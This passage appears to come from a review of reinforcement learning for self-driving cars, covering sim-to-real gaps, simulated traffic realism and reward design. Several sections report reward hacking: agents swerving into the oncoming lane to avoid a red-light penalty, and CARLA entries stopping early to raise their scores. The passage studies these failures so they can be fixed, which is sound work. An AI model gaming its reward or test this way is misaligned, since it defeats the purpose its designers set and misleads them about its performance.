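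The effect of the weather was also unclear. In rain, which reduced the grip by a third, 22.6% of trials passed, slightly more than the 20.1% in clear weather. Only 4.9% passed in fog, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials. The experiment shows that a 90% success rate in one set of conditions is weak evidence of success in others, but it can't show how much of the drop would occur on real roads.

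The researchers also performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an open parking lot. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the average of 181.6 in the successful simulated trials. However, peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times higher in the simulator, while the simulated car's body leaned only about a tenth as much. The real car was slower, but speed can't explain both differences, since a car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that CARLA's suspension is too stiff. The simulator predicted the car's final heading well, but it would be a poor guide to whether the car might roll over.

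### Varying the physics on purpose

The main remedy for the sim-to-real gap is domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulators instead of one. At the start of each drive, the program draws new values for properties such as tyre grip, steering strength and brake delay. It can also change the light and add noise or blur to the images. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest average reward J(π, ξ) over the whole range of ξ, where ξ stands for all these values. This makes the policy less dependent on simulator details that may be wrong, though it doesn't make any of the simulators more accurate.

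Goff and colleagues varied the car's simulated physics, including steering delay and wind. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a paper from Tartu, also varies how strongly the car steers and accelerates, without giving the agent this information.

The road tests by Osiński and colleagues give mixed support for varying the simulator during training. A policy trained with less variation in weather and image quality learned faster in the simulator but performed worst on the road of the ten policies tested. Varying the physics didn't help, as two policies trained with random changes to the steering, delays and speed measurements did worse on the road than the basic version. The researchers suspect that the ranges they chose for these changes didn't match the real car well. They had also measured the car's steering delay and maximum steering angle and set the CARLA simulator to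 match, so there may have been less mismatch left for random variation to address.

Too much variation in training makes a policy cautious. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres, but one that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 24. If both occur in training and the policy can't tell them apart, it must either start braking 24 metres away every time or sometimes collide. A policy with memory could use an earlier gentle stop to learn how well the brakes work. In the tests by Osiński and colleagues, however, the version with memory did slightly worse than the one without.

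Random sensor noise may also prepare a policy for the wrong kind of error. Suppose the noise shifts a pedestrian's apparent position by about a metre, independently in each frame. Averaging over ten frames shrinks the error to about 30 cm, so the policy can learn to rely on averages. Dirt on the lens or a low sun may distort every frame in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

Randomisation also can't cover dangers that nobody included. If the simulated grip ranges from dry to wet asphalt, the policy never practises on ice. Randomisation doesn't help when the equations are wrong, either. If CARLA's suspension is too stiff, varying the tyre grip will produce many cars that all lean too little, and a policy trained on them may never learn that a sharp swerve can tip a van over. Chandra Shekar and colleagues noticed the problem only because they had measurements from a real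 car.

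## Whether simulated road users behave like people

A policy learns which manoeuvres succeed in simulation, and that depends on how the simulated road users react. Suppose an agent turns left through a gap so short that it will crash unless the oncoming driver brakes. If simulated drivers always brake, the agent learns to take such gaps. If only 80% of real drivers brake, it will crash on one such turn in five. Better images and a more accurate tyre model wouldn't reveal the problem.

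### Four ways to fill a simulated street

In log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the agent. If the agent brakes a second earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out that replayed traffic therefore makes people look far more aggressive than they are. An agent trained in it may never learn that a human driver would let it merge.

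The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has the opposite fault, which Montali and colleagues describe as being "overly accommodating". Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It describes a single lane, in which each car reacts only to the one ahead. The car's acceleration is

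dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)),

where s₀ is the gap between stationary cars, T the time gap the driver likes to keep, Δv the closing speed and b a comfortable rate of braking.

For example, an IDM car might be travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when the agent pulls out of a side street 20 metres ahead at 5 m/s. With the settings of a recent benchmark (v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s²), the desired gap is 1 + 15 + 17.7 = 33.7 metres. The IDM car's acceleration is then 1 − 0.2 − 2.8, or about −2 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the agent pulls out only 10 metres ahead, the formula gives −10.5 m/s², which is harder braking than most cars can manage on dry asphalt. Braking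 at 1.25 m/s² would avoid contact as long as the agent kept its speed.

The IDM driver also reacts instantly and does the same thing every time. Treiber and colleagues count the model's lack of accidents as an advantage, which makes sense for studying traffic jams. But an agent that trains among such drivers can learn that cutting people off is safe. IDM cars also stay in their lanes, so they never cut in front of the agent.

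Simulated road users trained on human recordings should be less predictable than hand-programmed ones. One of the best-known models, SMART, predicts the next half-second of movement for everyone in the scene, choosing from a fixed set of short movements much as a language model chooses the next word. Such models can reproduce hesitation and impatience that nobody programmed, but they also make mistakes that people rarely make. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) note that the top two entries in a 2024 competition collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded drivers almost never did either. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) write that many of these models hardly react to the self-driving agent, or react less and less sensibly as a simulation goes on.

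In self-play, the other drivers do react, and they improve along with the agent. But they may settle on habits that work only among themselves. Two copies that meet at a narrow gap might always let the one on the left go first. They would never collide with each other, but a human driver wouldn't know the rule. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

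### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

If a policy has adapted to copies of itself, it should do worse when the traffic changes. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built a benchmark called BehaviorBench to test this. They ranked scenes from Waymo's recordings by how much the driver had to interact with other road users, using measures such as how many crossed the driver's path and how long the driver was less than three seconds from a collision. They halved a scene's score if the driver could reach the destination without turning or changing lanes. The 1,000 highest-ranked scenes form the main test.

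In each scene, the policy under test drives one car and a traffic model drives the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements. The score for a scene is

G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring),

where the three measures of driving quality run from 0 to 1. G is 1 if the car reaches its destination without leaving the road or causing a collision, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the results and multiply by 100.

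Their self-play policy learned from a simple reward for arriving and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in the table come from a second self-play policy, whose driving style changes with its reward settings.

| Surrounding traffic | Score | Destination reached | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% |
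| Aggressive drivers | 58.4 | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Normal drivers | 54.1 | 88.8% | 3.4% |
| Mixture of the three styles | 51.5 | 86.8% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| Cautious drivers | 44.3 | 76.0% | 5.9% |
| Replayed human traffic | 38.8 | 63.7% | 21.2% |

The policy scored only 59.5 even when driving among copies of itself, although it nearly always reached its destination. It lost most of the remaining points for jerky driving and poor lane-keeping, which its reward didn't penalise. In replayed traffic its score fell to 38.8. Its driving quality was about the same there, so the drop came almost entirely from scenes it failed to complete.

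The replayed cars can't react to the agent, so the replay result is not a clean test of driving among people. A replayed car may pull in front of the agent because the recorded driver wasn't in the agent's position. If the two collide, BehaviorBench may count the agent at fault, because it generally assigns fault to a car that closes in on a vehicle ahead. Still, a cautious rule-based planner caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes, so many of the policy's crashes may have been avoidable. The planner avoided collisions largely by hanging back, and it reached its destination only about a fifth of the time.

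The results in reactive traffic are better evidence that the policy had adapted to its copies. Distelzweig and colleagues tested it repeatedly during training, up to 10¹¹ steps, or about 320 years of driving. Its at-fault collision rate was near zero among copies but remained about ten times as high in IDM traffic, where more self-play of the same kind brought no steady improvement. The gap was even wider for a policy trained with a more detailed reward.

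The policy also hit cautious drivers more than six times as often as aggressive ones. This is probably because its copies drive assertively, so it drives as if the car ahead will move on and runs into drivers who hesitate, who are common on real streets.

In 1,000 random scenes, which are easier, the policy's score fell less, from 64.0 among copies of itself to 53.1 in replayed traffic. Neither test includes traffic lights or stop signs, and cars disappear when they reach their destinations, so the tests leave out some situations where drivers have to work out who goes first.

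Distelzweig and colleagues also combined the policy with the rule-based planner, which drives until it can't find an acceptable path and then hands over to the policy. Adding the rules helped most with IDM traffic, whose simulated drivers also follow rules. The combination caused collisions in 0.5% of the interactive scenes with IDM traffic and 14.6% of those with replayed traffic.

### How to score realism

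The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which those crash-prone models did well, measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. A traffic model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The evaluation estimates how probable the recorded outcome was, given the 32 simulations. For instance, if the real driver slowed to 4 m/s and the simulated driver was close to that speed in a quarter of the runs, the recorded speed gets a probability of roughly 0.25.

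The evaluation does this for nine measures. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) sorts them into three groups: motion, such as speed and acceleration; interaction, such as the distance to other objects; and the car's position relative to the road. A weighted average, in which collisions count more, combines the measures into a single score between 0 and 1, which the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the Realism Meta-Metric.

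In practice, the scores fall in a much narrower range. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the human recordings scored 0.80 and random driving scored 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, IDM traffic 0.67 and the self-play policy 0.64. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore be substantial. The scoring has changed over the years, so comparisons are safest within one study.

A traffic model can get a high average score without reproducing rare, dangerous behaviour. The challenge's test set has 44,920 scenes of eight seconds each, or about 100 hours. Even if every scene had ten vehicles moving at 50 km/h, they would cover only about 50,000 km in total, about 6% of the average distance between police-reported crashes in the US, so the recordings probably contain few serious crashes, if any. Leaving out drivers who fall asleep or look at their phones would barely lower a model's score.

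The score also falls only slightly if the model adds crashes that people wouldn't have. If one simulated run in 100 contains a collision, which is one crash every 13 minutes, the probability that the model gives to a recorded scene without a collision falls from 1 to 0.99. If collisions made up a quarter of the score, the total would drop by only 0.0025.

The score can also penalise sensible driving. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated driver who legally continued along the road but scored low because the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, a model even scores better if it repeats the apparent collision.

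Researchers can instead count strange events directly. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) measures how often they happen among all moving road users, whereas the official score covers only selected ones, mostly those with long, complete recordings. This should expose a model that crashes every 13 minutes. Researchers would still need far more data on human driving to show that simulated drivers make serious mistakes as often as people do.

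### Can varied driving styles replace human data?

Gigaflow chooses reward settings at random so that copies of the policy behave differently and it can't rely on one set of habits. Distelzweig and colleagues call this highly effective, but point out that it needs a huge amount of training and that someone has to choose the range of settings. Sisask and colleagues reproduced the method and confirmed that changing the settings changes the behaviour.

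Different behaviour isn't necessarily human, though. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *SHRED* that Gigaflow's traffic reached 0.619 on the 2023 version of the realism score. In that test, Gigaflow's policy drove the vehicles and bicycles, while a simple script controlled the pedestrians.

SHRED trained all three kinds of road user by self-play, again without human examples, but gave each kind its own physics and rewards. Pedestrians turn on the spot and may wait at the kerb, and a vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. This traffic scored 0.631. When all road users had the same physics and rewards, the score fell to 0.604, below Gigaflow's. Giving each kind its own physics and rewards therefore helps, but the gain over Gigaflow is modest.

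Wu and colleagues add road users that follow programmed rules, including people who cross outside crosswalks, as well as parked cars, construction zones and groups of crashed vehicles. A policy can't develop its own conventions with these road users, because they don't learn. But the simulation may still lack kinds of dangerous behaviour that the programmers didn't think to include.

### Adding human driving to self-play

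A more direct remedy is to keep self-play but penalise behaviour that differs too much from human driving. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues use a reference model, a larger network trained on human recordings, to estimate at each step how likely a person would be to choose each possible action. The agent receives extra reward for likely actions, and training also keeps the probabilities it assigns to all actions close to the reference model's. During training, the reference model receives information about the entire scene, but the finished policy drives without it and uses only local information.

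This raised the realism score from 0.710 for ordinary self-play to 0.741. The reference model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly. For pedestrians and cyclists, the score rose from 0.648 to 0.729. Most of the improvement came from keeping the spread of choices close to the reference model's, while the extra reward for likely actions had little effect. Human driving varies, and a policy that always picks the most likely action loses that variety.

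The reference model learned from a very large set of recordings. In June 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues reported that 30 minutes of human driving can be enough. They took 200 nine-second recordings of Waymo's own test car with an expert human at the wheel, and trained a small network to copy them. A policy then learned by self-play from scratch, with a penalty for differing from this network in the situations it reached. For each situation, the penalty is

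0.075 × Σ h(x) ln[h(x) / p(x)],

where h(x) is the probability that the copying network chooses action x, p(x) is the probability that the policy does, and the sum covers all actions. It is zero if the two agree. If the network would wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time, and the policy does the reverse, the sum is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76 and the penalty is 0.13. The policy can still depart from human habits if that brings enough reward, so it isn't limited to the copying network's mediocre driving.

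With 30 minutes of data, the realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. At-fault collisions with replayed traffic fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. SMART with further training, which had learned from the full Waymo dataset, scored higher for realism (0.755) but caused collisions in more scenes (1.6%).

The collisions also became less severe with human data. The share of at-fault collisions in which the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3% (about 50 collisions) to 2.0% (about one). Ordinary self-play agents rushed to their destinations in an average of 3.8 seconds, while those with human data took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and yielded more at intersections.

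However, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. If the two kinds of failure count equally, this increase offsets more than half of the reduction in collisions. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, at-fault collisions with replayed traffic fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. With IDM traffic in the same scenes, they fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Self-play also used real data beyond the 30 minutes of human examples, taking its maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. When trained on only ten scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of tests, even with the human examples. A developer entering a new city might need little recorded driving for the policy to copy, but would still need a wide variety of streets and traffic situations for it to practise in.

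Collision rates from different studies are hard to compare. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy caused collisions in 9.5% of randomly chosen scenes with replayed traffic, while the June study's policy trained without human data did so in 2.1%. Both teams used PufferDrive and Waymo's recordings, but their vehicle physics, rewards and rules for assigning blame differed. The gap between these two baseline rates is much larger than the improvement from adding human data.

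### What nobody has tested with people

A policy can also do well in replayed traffic by learning to avoid cars that never react, without learning to share a road with cars that do. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly in replayed traffic, at-fault collisions there fell to 0.2–0.3% of scenes. But the same policies caused collisions in 0.8–1.2% of scenes when copies of themselves drove the other cars.

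Chang, Rangesh and colleagues tried to show that their simulated traffic is better for judging other driving software. They scored 38 planners in replayed traffic, in their reference model's traffic and in their own. The scores in their own traffic correlated least with those in replayed traffic, and they take this as evidence that their simulated drivers react more. They may well be right, but the result doesn't show that the drivers react as people would, because drivers who always gave way would also produce scores that differ from those in replayed traffic.

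None of these experiments included a person who could respond to the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how far their results carry over to the road. A safe next step would be to have people drive alongside the policy in a driving simulator. If they brake hard or misjudge what it will do at a merge where its copies had no trouble, the policy has learned the wrong habits. The test could also compare ordinary self-play with the version that uses human data. People may take more risks in a simulator, though, because a crash can't hurt them.

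It would be harder to find out how people treat a driverless car. The human examples in the June study come from a car with an expert driver, so they show how traffic behaves around a human driver. Pedestrians may step out more readily in front of a driverless car that always stops, and drivers may cut in front of it more often if it always gives way. If people adapt like this, even a traffic model that perfectly matches the old recordings will become less accurate as driverless cars become more common.

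## Whether agents learn the traffic rules or the simulator's scoring

Even if simulated road users behaved exactly like people, an agent would learn only what the scoring rewards. A simulator represents traffic law only through the infractions and penalties that its programmer chose. If running a red light earns more reward than the penalty takes away, the agent learns to run it. The agent also receives no penalty for getting past the light in a way that the simulator's test for the offence doesn't detect.

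Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward is hackable if pursuing it can make the outcome worse by the designer's real standard. By that definition, most rewards used in practice are hackable to some degree. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the agent is at fault for doing well at a badly specified task.

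### What CARLA charges for hitting a pedestrian

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed times an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor. The current formula, from CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

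P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Factor in version 1.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 | Score for a full route with one infraction (1.0 / 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 / 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 / 59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 / 63 |
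| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 / 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 / 80 |

An agent that hits a pedestrian and drives on to its destination scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. An agent that stops halfway without hurting anyone also scores 50 (50 × 1). Both versions of the formula produce this tie. Under the current formula, an agent that runs three red lights on empty streets scores 45, less than the agent that hit the pedestrian.

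The same numbers determine how much risk an agent should take to maximise its score. Suppose it has completed 90% of a route without an infraction and one dangerous crossing remains. Stopping scores 90. Going on scores 100 if the agent crosses safely and 50 if it hits a pedestrian, so going on has the higher expected score as long as the chance of hitting someone is below 20%. With half the route left, going on scores at least as much as stopping, even if the agent is certain to hit one pedestrian.

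The organisers use the score to rank software, and giving zero for any collision would make it hard to tell weak entries apart. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that a collision can also lower the score more than its coefficient alone would, because it often blocks the route or uses up the time allowed. Still, anyone who trains or tunes software to maximise this score accepts the penalties it assigns.

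### Stopping early to score higher

Competitors did tune their software to the score. Version 2.0 of the Leaderboard kept the multiplied penalties but had much longer routes, with around 100 difficult situations in each. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when it pays to give up. If an agent's infractions multiply the penalty by I per kilometre on average, and it drives a fraction x of a route L kilometres long, its expected score is about

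100x × I^(xL).

Driving further raises x but shrinks the second factor, so the score peaks at −1/ln I kilometres, or at the end of the route if that comes first. The researchers estimated I = 0.43 for their own software, so it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km, on routes averaging 10.3 km. The formula predicts a score of about 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for completing the route.

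They then had the software set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. On CARLA's public validation routes, the score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%. They acknowledge that the driving was no better. The designers added this trick by hand to a network trained by imitation, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same score might well discover it on its own.

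Zimmerlin and colleagues came second in one of the two tracks of the 2024 CARLA challenge. The highest-scoring entry in their comparison got 6.9 points out of 100 and completed 18.1% of the route. The team concludes that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly, though some may have got stuck.

The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard acknowledged in 2025 that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software, and they replaced the scoring formula. If an agent's infractions add k to the new formula's denominator per kilometre, it scores 100x / (1 + kLx) after completing a fraction x of a route L kilometres long. This score always rises with x, so on average an agent now gains by continuing. An agent that can recognise an unusually dangerous stretch may still gain by stopping before it, as in the example where the agent has completed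 90% of the route.

### Rewards that make a crash better than staying parked

Designers usually write a separate reward for training, and they choose from many possible terms. Delavari and colleagues list one that gives a small bonus for every step without a collision, even when the car is parked.

Knox and colleagues tested nine published reward functions for driving by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Under seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher total reward.

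They also calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 1 point, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −1, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving breaks even at one success per crash, or one crash every 15 km. To move the break-even point to the US average of 829,000 km between police-reported crashes, the designer would have to score the crash at about −83,000. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving broke even at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

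An agent that still drives badly may learn to avoid very large penalties by not moving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained on rewards containing only penalties tended to stay still or barely move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

Designers can also discourage standing still by penalising lost time, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) warn in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that this may make crashing score better than waiting. If an agent loses 0.01 points for every tenth of a second it waits and 1 point for a crash, an agent stuck behind a broken-down truck for more than ten seconds would have scored higher by driving into it. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise rewards that give the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

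### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia, who want to put a self-play policy into a real car, give the most detailed account of what agents learn from such penalties. In their August 2026 study, agents practised on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each agent had its own penalty settings, as in Gigaflow.

| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
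| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road at v m/s | 0 to −1, times (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | 0 to −0.01 per step |
| Staying near the lane centre, pointing along the lane, moving forward | Small rewards per step |
| Crossing the line at a stop or yield sign | Nothing |

An agent driving at the speed limit reaches a waypoint about every five seconds, so it earns roughly 0.05 points a second. If we count the points missed while waiting as a loss, an agent with a red-light penalty of 0.1 scores higher by running a light whenever the junction is clear and the wait would exceed two seconds. At the maximum penalty of 1, which the researchers used in their tests, the wait would have to exceed 20 seconds. Lights in training changed after at most ten seconds, so those agents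 would score higher by waiting.

The team trained two kinds of network, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets. On three sets of CARLA routes, both performed far worse than Gigaflow.

| Routes | Transformer: score (route completed) | Deep Sets: score (route completed) | Gigaflow: score (route completed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 29 (84%) | 30 (56%) | 93 (97%) |
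| LAV | 17 (80%) | 27 (52%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 23 (67%) | 18 (36%) | 92 (99%) |

The gap in scores between the Transformer and Gigaflow overstates the difference in danger, because their collision rates were broadly similar. The Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across the three sets. It lost most of its points for leaving routes unfinished and for other infractions, especially at traffic lights. On the LAV routes, Deep Sets scored ten points more than the Transformer, even though it hit vehicles more than twice as often and completed much less of the route. Deep Sets ran fewer red lights, and an agent that gets stuck early also has fewer chances to incur penalties.

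Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training simulator penalises a car for touching the line during a red light, whereas CARLA also penalises one that has passed the line but isn't yet fully inside the junction. The agent was therefore tested on a different definition of a violation from the one it had learned, and the legal definition may differ from both.

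The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The line in the training simulator covers only the lanes that enter the junction, so the agent avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This is probably more dangerous than running the light in its own lane, because the car may meet another one head-on. Gigaflow seems to have used a very similar penalty, but its agents ran hardly any red lights, so training evidently doesn't always lead agents to exploit a loophole. Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

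The researchers deliberately gave the agents no reward for stopping at stop signs and no penalty for driving through them, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the agent had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

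To test whether the agents had learned who has priority, the researchers sent two cars towards the same junction or roundabout in 63 scenarios, one on the main road and one on a side road with a line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the agents changed which car gave way in only one scenario. The agents had learned to avoid each other without learning the priority rule, and their way of doing so may work only among copies of the same policy.

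At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of scenarios and usually passed behind them in the rest. It did learn to turn from the correct lane without a specific reward for doing so, failing in one of 128 scenarios.

Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses, and another for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. They haven't found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has given way at a line, so they suggest learning that from human driving. They also want larger networks, longer training, and simulated sensors that sometimes miss things. They think the current policy collides and leaves the road too often to be used on real roads, and follows traffic rules too inconsistently.

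### Why the best score is usually too high

A high simulated score can be misleading even if the reward has no loophole, because choosing the policy with the best score favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias.

Let J(π) be the real performance of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its score in an imperfect simulator. Suppose the simulator's errors are as likely to flatter a policy as to hurt it, so that the average of Ĵ(π) over all the errors the simulator might have is J(π). The highest score is always at least as high as the score of any policy we name in advance, including the one that is really best. Taking averages gives

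E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max J(π).

The difference between the two sides is the bias. The policy with the highest score can't actually perform better than the best policy, so on average its score exceeds its real performance by at least this difference.

For example, suppose ten policies would each score 80 on real roads, and their simulator scores have independent, normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten simulator scores will average nearly 88, about 1.54 standard deviations too high. With a hundred equally good policies, the highest will average between 92 and 93.

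*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum entry, quotes their example of three equally good options, where the one that looks best appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

Choosing by score can still be worthwhile. If the policies' real quality varies as much as the errors in their scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. But reinforcement learning searches far more than ten policies, and each update moves towards whatever scores higher, so it can find errors that a random choice would miss. The comma.ai policy did this when it used flaws in its images as clues. Running the winner again with different simulated traffic would expose a lucky score, but a fault in the images or the tyre model would remain.

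Muratore and colleagues tested this on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator nearly always failed on the real machines, while those trained with varied physics mostly succeeded.

One proposed test for when to stop training takes a candidate policy trained in one set of simulators and trains copies of it further in other sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate in their own sets, the candidate has probably adapted to peculiarities of its simulators, and training starts again with more simulators. The test limits the expected loss in performance only if the real machine resembles the simulators within the range of settings used for training. The method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts that range using the policy's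 results on the real system, which can correct a bad initial guess but requires real trials.

### When finding the flaws is cheap

Supporters of simulation can reply that these faults are a reason to use it. An agent that swerves into the oncoming lane in a simulator endangers nobody, and the designers can correct the reward and train again.

Researchers can often correct a flawed reward if someone watches the agent drive. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed produced agents that only accelerated until they crashed, so the researchers reduced it. When agents later got stuck changing lanes back and forth, the researchers added a reward for keeping to the right. Because the agents were driving in simulation, these mistakes wasted only computing time.

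Simple measurements can also help. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of the simulated drivers seemed to respond well to a speed setting, but the researchers found that most drivers had stalled when they counted how many moved less than 10 cm per step.

Designers can close some loopholes before training starts. One benchmark compares a planned path with paths that human raters have judged, but only at three and five seconds into the drive, so the planned path could stray at other times without affecting the score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks at one, two and four seconds to its training reward. It still reports results on the standard benchmark, which lacks those checks.

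Inspection works less well for rare faults. If an agent exploits a loophole in one drive in 10,000, someone who watches 500 randomly chosen drives has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Repeated corrections may also remove the obvious faults and leave the subtle ones. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that such rewards suit the situations the designers happened to test and may have unknown effects elsewhere.

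The reply fails if the training and test simulators share the flaw and nobody looks at the drives. The Tartu training simulator doesn't count driving around the end of the line as a red-light infraction, so a test there would have recorded none of the 18 or so cases, however many drives it included. CARLA flagged them because it detects the offence differently. That difference also produced more than 90 violations of the other kind, and the researchers had to look through the recordings to tell the two kinds apart.

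A second simulator is therefore most useful if another team wrote its rules and physics independently. Even then, both teams may have made the same simplification, such as leaving out loose gravel, so the developer eventually needs to test in a real car. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, name simulation optimisation bias as one cause of the sim-to-real gap. They trained a steering controller for an electric car and replaced parts of the simulation with real hardware in stages, ending with tests on a proving ground. There, a policy that relies on a fault in the simulator can fail away from other traffic.

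## Whether simulation covers what goes wrong on real roads

Tests in a second simulator or on a proving ground can reveal a fault only if someone stages the situation in which it appears. An agent that never encountered a flooded road in training has had no chance to learn to stop for one, even if the simulator's tyre model is accurate and the training penalties are sensible.

Most situations get into a simulator because a car recorded them or an engineer thought of them. Search methods can find dangerous combinations that nobody planned, as Feng and colleagues did with hostile traffic, but only among the behaviours the traffic model allows. This leaves out situations so strange that nobody thinks of them, as well as the many untried versions of familiar ones such as roadworks. Developers mostly advertise solutions for the strange situations, but the failures that led to Waymo's recalls mostly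 involved familiar ones.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 to try to fill these gaps. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate camera images and the output of its cars' lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. General video may include many floods and fires, which are rare in a fleet's own recordings.

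Engineers can send the simulated car along a different route from the recorded one, rearrange the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or set the weather or create an entire scene by describing it in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have registered. A more efficient version runs longer scenes, where stable quality is harder to maintain.

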